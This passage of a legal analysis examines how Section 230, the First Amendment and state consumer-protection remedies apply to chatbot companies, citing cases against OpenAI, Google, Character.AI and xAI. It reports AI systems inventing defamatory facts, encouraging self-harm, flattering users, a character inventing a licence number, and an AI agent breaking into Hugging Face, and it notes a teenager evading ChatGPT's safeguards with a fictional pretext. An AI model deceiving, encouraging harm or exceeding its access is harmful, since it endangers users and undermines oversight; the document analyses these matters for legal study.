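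### Which chatbot companies have raised the defence

Two defamation cases against chatbot companies have produced detailed rulings, but neither ruling turned on Section 230.

In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzling money from a gun rights group. Walters sued OpenAI, which won without a trial in May 2025 (*Walters v. OpenAI*). The Georgia court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors and the other circumstances. The journalist had not believed it, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this output would probably be false. OpenAI won under ordinary defamation law and does not appear to have relied on Section 230.

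Google used a similar defense against Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who alleges that its AI falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes, and continued after he complained to the company. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court considered three arguments from Google, none based on Section 230. Google argued that Starbuck had not properly alleged damages, publication to other people, or actual malice, which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is. On July 24, Adams refused to dismiss the case. Google had cited *Walters* and its own warnings about accuracy, but she wanted evidence of which warnings users had seen.

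Character.AI did not use Section 230 to defend itself against Megan Garcia's lawsuit, according to Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group. Furlong, who worked on the case against the company, said the omission was a kind of recognition that the defence was probably not valid for chatbots (Nolan, 2025, *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*).

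In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit by Adam Raine's family, OpenAI argued that Section 230 bars their claims, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. This was one of many defences in the answer, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

These choices suggest that companies doubt the defence, but they don't prove it. A defendant can leave an argument out of an early motion and use it later. Listing the argument in the answer to the complaint takes little effort, and omitting it may forfeit it. Still, a successful Section 230 motion could have ended *Garcia* before anyone gathered evidence, and Character.AI sought dismissal on other grounds. It may have wanted to argue that its chatbots' output was protected speech, and a company that defends a reply as its own expression will have trouble arguing that someone else provided it.

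Cases over images could produce a ruling sooner. In March 2026, three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI, alleging that Grok had turned photographs of them into sexual images. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes the case as a possible test of Section 230. xAI could argue that a user supplied both the photograph and the instruction. The teenagers could answer that the photograph was lawful until Grok altered it, much like the example of the editor who deletes "not".

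### Five kinds of output

#### A verbatim quotation from a website

If a user asks about a local builder and the chatbot quotes a defamatory review word for word with a link to its source, Section 230 probably protects the company that runs the chatbot. The reviewer provided the information, and the chatbot repeated it much as a search engine would. Of the five predictions, this one is the least likely to be wrong.

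The protection covers only what the reviewer wrote. If the user asks whether the builder is a crook and the chatbot answers "Yes" before quoting the review, the protection does not cover the "Yes". In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), the Ninth Circuit also held that the original author must have provided the material in circumstances that suggested it was for publication online. A company would therefore have a weaker defence if its model reproduced a private letter.

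#### A summary of search results

Liability for summaries is the hardest to predict. If a newspaper's website falsely reports that a restaurant failed an inspection, and a chatbot accurately condenses the report, the falsehood came from the newspaper. The chatbot's developer could rely on the word "digest" in the statute and argue that shortening the article added nothing unlawful.

A chatbot company could also cite *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016). A Google search result ran together text about two adjacent court cases, putting a man's name beside a reference to a child abuse offence that had nothing to do with him. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google because the words came from another website and Google had only shortened them automatically.

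A chatbot's summary usually contains more of its own wording, however, and it may combine sources incorrectly. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* describes a German case in which the court held Google responsible after its AI Overview, the summary above its search results, confused a publisher with other companies suspected of fraud. German courts do not apply Section 230, but the case shows how a summary can be wrong even if every source is accurate. An American court would probably protect a faithful summary and allow a claim over a confused one, although neither result is certain.

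#### An invented fact

In late 2024, customers began cancelling contracts with Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company. Some said they had found claims through Google that the company had settled a deceptive sales case with the state's attorney general. No such case existed, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Wolf River blames Google's AI and says the cited sources did not contain the claim, according to Baughman, who has an interest in the outcome because she represents Starbuck in a similar case.

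If Wolf River is right, Google cannot name anyone else as the provider of the information, so Section 230 should not apply. That prediction is nearly as safe as the one about quotations. The same reasoning applies to an invented medical dose, which can do more harm than a false accusation. A plaintiff would still have to prove the rest of the claim, which Walters failed to do.

#### A reply from a character written by another user

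Character.AI's users write descriptions of characters, and the company's model writes the characters' replies. The two need separate treatment under Section 230, as Pennsylvania's case over the character Emilie shows. A user apparently wrote the description that called her a doctor of psychiatry. Section 230 probably protects Character.AI for displaying that line, as it protected Roommates.com for displaying what users wrote in its comments box.

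The model added the invalid licence number that Emilie gave the investigator, unless her creator had supplied it, and the number made the deception more convincing. The company could argue that the model was only playing the part a user had given it. Under *Bouck*, though, the model's words are not the user's merely because a user inspired them. The state has the better argument, but it is less certain than it would be for an invented fact, because the user chose the feature that made the character unlawful.

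A companion app that rents its model from another company may have an additional defence. The app's owner could argue that the model provider is "another information content provider". If a court agreed, Section 230 would protect the app but not the model provider. The argument would fail if the app's system instructions had helped produce the harmful reply, for instance by telling the model to discourage users from leaving. No court appears to have ruled on this.

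#### Encouragement of self-harm

If a user tells a chatbot that he is thinking of harming himself and it encourages him, Section 230 probably does not protect the company under the material-contribution test. The user raised the subject, but the chatbot added the encouragement that makes the reply harmful.

OpenAI might emphasise the user's role. In Adam Raine's case, his parents say he got past ChatGPT's warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as building a character. That evidence could matter a great deal to negligence and shared fault, but it matters less to Section 230, which does not depend on how reasonable the company's safeguards were. Even when a model treats a real person as a fictional character, it is still the writer of any encouragement it gives him.

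The company would have a stronger defence if the chatbot had only repeated facts from a public website. A real conversation may mix such facts with the model's own advice, and a court might have to separate them. That possibility, and the lack of any ruling on a chatbot, make this prediction less certain than the one about invented facts.

### Claims about promises and design

Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 through the second part of the test, by suing over something other than the publication of information. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) is the main precedent. Three young men died in a high-speed car crash after one of them used a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. The parents alleged that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for going faster than 100 miles an hour, and that Snap knew this. The Ninth Circuit let the parents sue over the filter's design because Snap could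 have made the app safer without removing or editing anything a user had posted.

The same reasoning applies better to claims about a chatbot's age checks, memory and parental controls than to claims about sycophancy, which is hard to separate from what a reply says. A company could argue that a sycophancy claim treats it as the speaker, but it would still have to show that someone else provided the sycophantic replies. When Meta asked a Los Angeles judge to throw out the March 2026 addiction verdict, it argued that the young woman was addicted to third-party content, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. OpenAI has no comparable body of third-party posts to which it could attribute a user's harm.

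A claim about a company's own promises can also avoid the defence. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo* (2024), an anonymous messaging app had promised to ban bullies and reveal their identities but allegedly never did. The Ninth Circuit allowed claims that the company had misled its users, because those claims would hold it to its own promises. It rejected the product liability claims, which in its view were based on the company's failure to control users' messages. Massachusetts's highest court was more willing to accept design claims when it allowed the state's case against Meta.

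Labeling a claim as deception does not by itself avoid Section 230. The plaintiffs in *Suddeth* accused Meta of misrepresenting the safety of its platforms, partly under the same Florida statute that the state is using against OpenAI. Seeborg held that Section 230 barred those claims because, in substance, they blamed Meta for failing to warn people about other users' scams. Goldman's *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon* describes a similar decision from October 2025, in which a Delaware court rejected design, warning and misrepresentation claims against Snap over an adult who had preyed on a child.

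The difference between *Yolo* and *Suddeth* gives states a reason to base their claims on a specific promise, such as an assurance that protections for teenagers are on by default, rather than a general complaint that a product was unsafe. Even if Florida's wording is too general, the state is less vulnerable to a Section 230 defense than the *Suddeth* plaintiffs were, because the danger it alleges comes from ChatGPT's replies, not strangers' posts. California's public nuisance case is even further from Section 230, because breaking into a computer is not publishing someone else's information.

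### Bills to exclude generative AI

In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. It would have removed most of Section 230's protection from claims involving a service's use or provision of generative AI. Hawley tried to pass it without a full vote, but Senator Ted Cruz objected, and the bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. Congress does not appear to have passed a similar bill since. Other senators have proposed repealing Section 230 completely, which Hawley also supports, but it remains in force.

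The 2023 bill covered any claim that involved a service's use of generative AI, so a website that used a model to translate a user's post accurately might have lost Section 230 protection. A narrower bill could remove protection only from text that a model adds and keep it for faithful translations and quotations. This would probably change little for invented facts or encouragement of self-harm, which already seem to fall outside Section 230, but it could settle the harder cases of search summaries and characters that users write.

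## The First Amendment defence

Congress could repeal Section 230, but neither Congress nor a state can repeal the First Amendment. The First Amendment can also protect a company's own words, while Section 230 shields it only from liability for other people's. Because the First Amendment limits statutes and court orders as well as damages, a state could prove that a chatbot's design is unfair and still be unable to get the order it wants.

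The First Amendment restrains government, but a company can also invoke it when a private family sues. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a state restricts speech when its courts make a newspaper pay damages for what it printed. Tone, who works for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, argues in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* (2026) that liability for chatbots poses a greater danger to speech. Unlike a newspaper, Tone argues, an AI developer cannot review every sentence before publication, so it might respond to lawsuits by stopping its chatbot from discussing whole subjects.

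### Three versions of the argument

A company can argue that a chatbot's replies are its own speech. Corporations have free-speech rights, so it doesn't matter that the chatbot has none. But this position undercuts a Section 230 defence.

A company can avoid that problem by relying on its users' right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from abroad only if the addressee requested it. The court based its decision on the readers' rights, not those of the foreign publishers. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's replies might be protected even if nobody counts as their author.

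Finally, a company can argue that tuning a model is an editorial choice, like a newspaper's decision about what to print. The main precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how large platforms could remove or rank users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts by its own standards.

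Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed but raised questions about AI. She asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners "hand the reins" to an AI tool and tell it to remove hateful posts. She did not answer, and no other justice joined her opinion.

Her question suggests that some kinds of tuning are more expressive than others. OpenAI's staff choose what the model should say when they write a rule that ChatGPT must not encourage self-harm, but nobody chooses a message when a company trains a model towards whatever earns a thumbs-up from users. The company therefore has a weak argument that sycophancy resulting from such training is an editorial choice, although it could still rely on its users' rights.

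### What the judge decided in *Garcia*

Character Technologies relied heavily on free speech when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death. According to *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, the company argued that courts had consistently dismissed similar claims against media companies and that a win for Garcia would violate users' right to interact with its chatbots.

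Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights. In her *Order* (2025), she compared it to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law against selling beer to young men. This decided only who could raise the argument, and the company still had to show that its chatbots' output was speech.

Character A.I. compared its chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media. Judge Conway responded that the company had not explained how they were similar, or "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech." She found Justice Barrett's questions instructive and concluded that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

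Conway did not rule out that the output was speech, and the company could have raised the defence again once there was evidence. A brief from TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, had urged her to go further, arguing that model output cannot be speech because it lacks human intent. The brief also argued that the issue needed evidence and was unsuitable for an early ruling, which is closer to what she decided.

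Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, objected that stringing words together is the definition of speech, and that the only question for a court is who is speaking. He is probably right, because once Conway had accepted that users' rights were at issue, the lack of a human author should have mattered less. But Goldman was also uncomfortable with the company relying on a listener's right to receive words that the listener allegedly became addicted to and used for self-harm.

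The ruling binds no other court because Conway is a trial judge. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) urged an immediate appeal, warning that early rulings on new media can become defaults for decades. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation also supported an immediate appeal. Conway refused to allow it, and the case settled before any higher court considered the issue.

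### Other rulings on chatbots and design

In defamation cases, courts have applied constitutional protections to chatbot output without fully resolving whether it is speech. Since *Sullivan*, the First Amendment has required public officials, and later public figures, to prove actual malice. Mark Walters lost to OpenAI in Georgia partly because he could not prove it. The law firm Davis+Gilbert contrasts that ruling with *Garcia*, which Conway decided the same week.

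Google raised the same requirement against Robby Starbuck. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's unusual attempt to prove malice with what a chatbot allegedly revealed about its maker. These cases suggest that judges find it natural to treat a chatbot's false statement much like a person's, at least in libel cases.

Companies can also cite rulings against claims about design. In *Angelilli v. Activision* (2025), a federal judge in Illinois rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive, reasoning that calling it addictive was another way of saying its features were engaging. A court also ruled against a family who blamed Netflix's algorithm for steering their daughter towards a series about suicide, writing that "[w]ithout the content, there would be no claim."

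That sentence could defeat a claim about sycophancy, but it is less likely to defeat a claim that OpenAI failed to check ages or link a parent's account.

No appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's replies are speech. *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle* (Miller, 2026) reports that the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting could let courts decide the question, unless the cases are sent to Canada first.

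### False information and instructions for crime

Chatbot companies' best precedent on false information is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, the mushroom guide case. The court rejected strict liability and held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. It mentioned the "gentle tug of the First Amendment" but based its decision on the limits of tort law, so the case doesn't establish that the Constitution always forbids such a duty.

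The comparison with chatbots is also imperfect. Putnam neither wrote nor edited the guide, while a chatbot company builds the system that composes the reply. The guide was the same for every reader, whereas a chatbot answers one person, who may have described their symptoms or state of mind.

Tone suggests treating such replies as advice from a stranger. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a man taunted a visitor into jumping into a water-filled trench, where he drowned. Pennsylvania's supreme court held that the taunts did not make the man liable because the victim was "an adult in full possession of all his mental faculties." That reasoning protects a company when a healthy adult follows bad advice about a leaking roof, but it gives little protection to a company whose chatbot advised a child or someone with delusions.

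Plaintiffs prefer *Rice v. Paladin* (1997). A contract killer had used a manual for murderers, and his victims' families sued its publisher. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar their claim that the publisher had aided the crime. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals. No chatbot company will concede that, and a plaintiff who alleges only carelessness cannot rely on *Rice* alone.

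#### The Florida State University cases

OpenAI argues in these cases that it is not liable when a criminal uses factual information from ChatGPT. According to IBTimes UK, its spokesperson said that ChatGPT's answers could be "found broadly across public sources on the internet" and did not encourage harm. If the spokesperson is right, OpenAI has a strong free-speech argument, because courts are very reluctant to punish anyone for sharing true information that is already public.

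The widow of one victim replied that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, Law360 reported. Her argument is stronger for allegations about OpenAI's conduct than for those about ChatGPT's words, such as one suit's claim that it flattered the gunman. The plaintiffs in a suit filed in May 2026 also say that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. That allegation is mostly about OpenAI's failure to act.

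*Braun v. Soldier of Fortune* (1992) may matter more than *Rice* here because it comes from the federal appeals court that covers Florida. A magazine had printed a "gun for hire" advertisement that led to a murder. The court allowed a negligence verdict against the magazine because the danger was obvious from the advertisement itself, without further investigation. The court reasoned that a looser standard would force publishers to investigate every advertiser. A judge who applied this rule to ChatGPT would ask whether the gunman's chats made the danger obvious. *Braun* concerned an advertisement, which gets less protection than other speech, so OpenAI could ask for an even stricter rule. No court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's free-speech argument yet.

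The defence is much weaker when an AI agent does something other than talk. Even Tone accepts that ordinary tort law may govern the Hugging Face break-in. California's nuisance case against OpenAI is therefore largely safe from this defence, although the state's claims about the company's public statements do concern speech.

### Four possible duties

Even if a chatbot's output is speech, a state can regulate some of it. Under strict scrutiny, the state must have a compelling reason for a restriction and use the least restrictive means available, and most restrictions fail this test. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state needs an important reason and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Some rules face an easier test or no test at all.

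| Duty | Test a court would probably apply | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Advertise truthfully | No scrutiny if the claim is misleading; intermediate if it is truthful | Stands |
| Display a warning | Lenient for plain facts; intermediate or strict for disputed claims | Depends on the wording |
| Check users' ages | Intermediate for sexual material; possibly strict for a whole chatbot | Stands for sexual material; uncertain otherwise |
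| Withhold certain replies from minors | Strict, unless the replies fall into an unprotected category | Narrow bans may stand; bans on whole subjects probably fail |

#### Truthful advertising

The duty not to mislead consumers is the most likely to survive a First Amendment challenge, because the amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. In *Illinois v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the Supreme Court let an attorney general sue fundraisers for lying to donors, although charitable fundraising has more protection than ordinary advertising.

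The main dispute will be over what counts as advertising. OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" almost certainly counts, but a warning in a research paper may not. Goldman argues that characters who insist they are real people are part of Character.AI's editorial content, not its marketing. If courts agree, Florida will have more trouble with its theory that ChatGPT deceives users by sounding human than with its claims about OpenAI's posts.

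#### A required warning

In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a state may make advertisers disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. A notice that a user is talking to an AI should pass this test easily. A warning that chatbots damage teenagers' mental health is less likely to pass because companies dispute that claim.

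Courts are considering similar warnings for social media. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued in November 2026 to stop a New York law requiring mental health labels. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that a court has already blocked a similar measure in Colorado. In opposing Minnesota's version, NetChoice has argued that social media's effect on mental health is a "highly controversial topic", according to MediaPost's *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law* (2026).

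A state would do better to require companies to disclose a specific fact, such as how often a chatbot's crisis filter failed in testing. It could also order a company to correct its own misleading claim, which would be easier to defend than making every company display the state's opinion.

#### Age checks

In May 2025, Goldman wrote that the First Amendment categorically prohibited mandatory age checks online "until we hear otherwise". The next month, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because minors have no right to such material and the burden on adults was incidental.

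The ruling helps a state that wants age checks for sexual role-play. It helps less with a general chatbot, because teenagers have a right to most of what ChatGPT tells them, and adults would have to prove their age to ask about history. But courts may extend the ruling. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Ohio's law restricting minors' use of social media. In *netchoice*, a collection of Techdirt posts, Masnick and Gellis criticise that decision and see it as a sign that age checks are spreading well beyond pornography. A state could improve its chances in court by requiring checks only for features such as romantic characters and leaving homework help open to everyone.

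#### A ban on certain replies to minors

This duty would change a chatbot's conversations the most, and it is the hardest to defend. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The court was not persuaded by studies showing only a correlation between games and aggression. A state would therefore need good evidence that the replies it wants to ban cause harm.

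The state could avoid strict scrutiny for sexual material that is obscene for minors. The law on encouraging suicide is less settled. Minnesota's supreme court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), but upheld the ban on assisting it. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), Massachusetts's highest court rejected a free-speech defence from a young woman who had pressured her boyfriend to kill himself. *Carter* suggests that a state can punish sustained pressure on a particular vulnerable person, and what some families allege is closer to that than to a general statement about suicide.

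Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) quotes Eugene Volokh's objection that most great literature is emotionally manipulative too, including *Romeo and Juliet*, which romanticises teenage suicide. But the play does not answer a reader who says he is in danger. A ban on urging an identified child to harm himself would not restrict the play or stop a chatbot from discussing it. A ban on all conversations about suicide would prevent that discussion and could also keep children from finding help.

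The outcome of a challenge to Washington's ban on simulated distress when a child tries to leave a chat is harder to predict. The state could argue that the ban targets a manipulative technique rather than an idea, but a judge would have to read the chatbot's reply to decide whether it broke the rule. A time limit or a ban on memory for minors would apply whatever the chatbot said, so it would probably face only intermediate scrutiny.

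### Officials who dislike an answer

Civil-liberties groups worry about what officials could do if courts ruled that chatbot output is not speech. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bloomberg Government that a state could then require chatbots to recognise only two genders. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that protecting AI speech is clearly better than letting the government decide which answers AI may give.

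In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that the answers might violate the state's consumer protection statute. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, so a state cannot prove it false as it could a claim about safety testing. Responding to the demand could still be costly, and cautious companies might stop their chatbots from answering political questions.

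Courts can stop some of these investigations. Texas used its consumer protection statute to investigate Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, after the group reported that advertisements on X appeared beside extremist posts. In May 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the state's demand for documents because the demand was probably retaliation for the group's journalism.

Lawyers for injured families reply that courts can protect a chatbot's political answers without protecting everything it says to a child. Matthew Bergman, who represents families suing Character.AI, denies that the output is speech, calling it "purely a process of statistical correlation." Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, argues more cautiously that even if the output is speech, it can still be a threat, incitement or sexual exploitation. Her argument answers Branum better than Bergman's, because it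 would let a court protect a chatbot's opinion of a president and still hold a company liable when its chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself.

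## Penalties, injunctions and consent judgments

A state that overcomes these defences and proves its case can ask the court for money, an order, or both. Only an order can directly require a safer chatbot, but the money at stake strongly affects what a company will agree to in a settlement.

### Counting violations

Florida can collect up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection statute, and California up to $2,500 for each violation of its Unfair Competition Law. It is less clear what counts as one violation when a company makes the same claim to millions of people.

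Suppose a company runs 20 advertisements falsely promising that its chatbot alerts parents whenever a child is in crisis. Two million people in the state use the chatbot, and each has 50 conversations with it while the advertisements run. The table gives the maximum penalty against a single defendant.

| What counts as a violation | Number of violations | Penalty at $10,000 each | Penalty at $2,500 each |
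|---|---|---|---|
| Each advertisement | 20 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Each user | 2 million | $20 billion | $5 billion |
| Each conversation | 100 million | $1 trillion | $250 billion |

Florida's maximum penalty per violation is four times California's, but counting each of the 2 million users as a violation, instead of each of the 20 advertisements, multiplies the total by 100,000. Even at $1 per violation, counting users would result in a $2 million penalty, ten times the maximum for 20 advertisements at Florida's rate.

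Courts have some freedom to decide what counts as one violation. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, California's supreme court counted one violation per customer, however many lies the seller had told that customer. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California judge counted about 275,000 violations in the company's marketing of pelvic mesh implants and imposed $1,250 for each, or $344 million. An appeals court cut the total to $302 million because the state had not proved what sales staff told doctors in person. A state suing over a chatbot's replies should have less trouble proving what was said, because it can demand the transcripts.

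Counting each conversation as a violation makes more sense for an unfair design than for a false advertisement, since each conversation exposes the user to the design again. But the Florida Attorney General puts OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion, so a $1 trillion penalty would exceed it. The US Supreme Court held in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) that the Constitution's ban on excessive fines applies to the states, and judges can set a penalty per violation far below the maximum. The theoretical total still gives a state leverage, because a company cannot be sure how a judge will count violations.

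Some of the claims against OpenAI could lead to smaller penalties. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in the state are under 13. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children whose data was unlawfully collected, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. California's total could be much lower. If a court counted only the 80 losses of control alleged by the California Attorney General's Office, the penalty at $2,500 each would be $200,000 per defendant. Unless California can also count the people whom OpenAI allegedly misled, the injunction will matter far more than the penalty.

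Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Technology Remedies*, reviewed nearly 100 earlier settlements and orders, including ones over tobacco, medicines and e-cigarettes. They concluded that money alone is unlikely to make products safer, especially when a company can pay out of its profits. Several of them work for Tech Justice Law, which represents families suing chatbot companies and so has an interest in broad orders. Their conclusion is convincing for penalties of the size California's 80 incidents would produce, but less certain for a penalty counted per user, which even a very large company might be unable to pay.

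### Florida's request for a temporary injunction

On September 28, 2026, soon after its case returned to state court, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, which would bind OpenAI while the case continues. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, describes the main terms. Florida wants the court to make OpenAI:

- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT
- develop no new models without independent safety guardrails
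- collect no data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards
- stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy
- stop giving ChatGPT a human-like manner, including first-person language
- stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged

Florida's attorney general is seeking guardrails on OpenAI's models that would have to come from third parties, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. OpenAI could keep building models if it accepted these safeguards, although some reports described the request as one to halt development.

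Much of the state's evidence concerns AI agents. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, the motion cites an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an agent's access to an Australian health statistics portal. It also cites news reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behaviour. Walker and Lotz note in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (2026) that the incidents vary in severity and that most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

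Florida argued that OpenAI had practically invited the order by calling for regulation: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." OpenAI's spokesperson replied that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves" and repeated the company's call for industry-wide policies. A company can consistently support a law that binds every developer and oppose an order that binds only one. No court appears to have ruled on the request yet.

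#### The test for a temporary injunction

A plaintiff seeking a temporary injunction in Florida generally must show that it is likely to win, that it will otherwise suffer harm money cannot repair, that no other legal remedy is adequate, and that the order would serve the public interest. Other states use similar tests. Vermont courts treat an injunction as an extraordinary remedy for cases where the right to relief is clear. A judge there applied that standard to a man's request to stop software updates that he said would destroy four "autonomous presences".

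A state has an advantage over private plaintiffs in seeking an injunction. In *Ware v. Polk County* (2005), a Florida appeals court presumed irreparable harm because a government was using its police power, its authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. A private plaintiff has to prove the harm, often before seeing the company's files. This may be why Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), filed against OpenAI in San Francisco, combined requests for emergency relief and expedited discovery, a faster exchange of evidence.

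Some of Florida's requests are more likely to succeed than others. The ban on misrepresentation is the easiest to justify, because OpenAI has no right to mislead consumers while it waits for trial. The data request follows COPPA's rules closely, although Florida still has to show that OpenAI knows it is dealing with children. Keeping all minors off ChatGPT would stop teenagers from using it even for homework and could violate their right to receive information, so a judge may prefer to restrict particular features.

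Florida's request about new models may also go beyond its complaint. The state filed the complaint on June 1, before the Hugging Face break-in, and most of its claims concern the ChatGPT that consumers use. Courts generally grant temporary relief only on claims the plaintiff has pleaded, so Florida may have to amend its complaint before a judge will consider restricting how OpenAI develops models.

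### Orders specific enough to obey

If a company disobeys an injunction, a judge can hold it in contempt and fine it until it complies, so the injunction has to tell the company what to do. Florida's court rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail without referring to another document. In *International Longshoremen's Association v. Philadelphia Marine Trade Association* (1967), the US Supreme Court threw out a contempt finding against a union because the judge had ordered it to comply with an arbitrator's award without explaining what that required. The appeals court in *LabMD* rejected an order for "reasonable" data security for a similar reason.

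Some of Florida's terms would need to be much more precise. The state would have to limit a ban on first-person language to statements in which ChatGPT describes itself as having feelings or experiences, because ChatGPT has to write "I" when a user asks for help with a job application. A ban on prolonging conversations would need to distinguish a tutor's follow-up question from a plea not to leave. "Independent safety guardrails" is even vaguer, because it doesn't specify who is independent, which models they must examine, or what happens if they find a problem.

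A consent judgment has to be clear too, but the Supreme Court held in *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986) that a consent decree may include relief the court could not have awarded if the plaintiff had won. A company accused only of deception could therefore agree to redesign its chatbot, and could probably accept limits on the chatbot's replies that the First Amendment would prevent a judge from imposing.

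### What a chatbot order could contain

Chapman and colleagues cite precedents for writing product design into a settlement. Honda and General Motors had to make concrete design changes, and Juul had to limit how many e-cigarettes a customer could buy. The outline below applies the same approach to a chatbot, using illustrative numbers.

| Measure | Possible term | How to check it | How it could fail |
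|---|---|---|---|
| Age assurance | Mistake no more than 5% of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults; give users of unknown age the teenage version | Accredited testers try the system on volunteers whose ages they know | A child uses a parent's account |
| Crisis response | Recognise at least 95% of test conversations that contain explicit signs of suicidal intent, and direct the user to human help | Clinicians write conversations that the company has not seen, including long ones | Real users hint at their intentions instead of stating them |
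| Companion features for minors | No romantic role-play, claims of human feelings, or pleas to stay | Investigators use teenage accounts and try to provoke each behaviour | The company replaces a banned feature with a similar one under another name |
| Testing before release | Run the full set of tests on every new model and every major change to tuning or system instructions | An auditor receives the results before launch and repeats a sample of the tests | The company calls a major change minor |
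| Incident reporting | Report deaths and serious injuries linked to the chatbot within 72 hours of learning of them | The auditor compares the reports with complaints, flagged chats and lawsuits | The company avoids learning of incidents |
| Outside auditor | The state chooses the auditor, the company pays, and the auditor can see models, records and staff | The state reviews the auditor's methods and the court receives its reports | The auditor checks paperwork instead of the chatbot |
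| Measurable thresholds | Set a maximum failure rate for each test and a deadline for correcting a breach | The auditor runs enough conversations to measure the rate reliably | The company trains its model to pass the test |

Age assurance is the easiest of these to enforce because the Meta settlement already sets maximum error rates for it. Incident reporting is the hardest, since an auditor cannot easily find an incident that nobody recorded. A state could reduce that problem by also requiring the company to review a random sample of conversations.

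#### Measuring replies that vary

A model can answer the same question well 99 times and badly the next. If each test conversation fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. An auditor who runs 100 conversations without a failure can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 conversations without a failure.

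OpenAI's 2025 estimate implies that roughly 1.2 million users a week may be suicidal. If each had one conversation about suicide with the chatbot that week, a 3% failure rate would mean 36,000 bad responses, and a 0.1% rate would mean 1,200.

Given these numbers, OpenAI might breach an order that ChatGPT must never encourage self-harm every week despite its best efforts, although such an order is easy to defend in public. An order with a maximum failure rate is more realistic but appears to tolerate some terrible replies. A state could combine a maximum rate with a duty to investigate and correct every serious failure the company discovers, so that staying within the limit would not excuse ignoring a child in danger.

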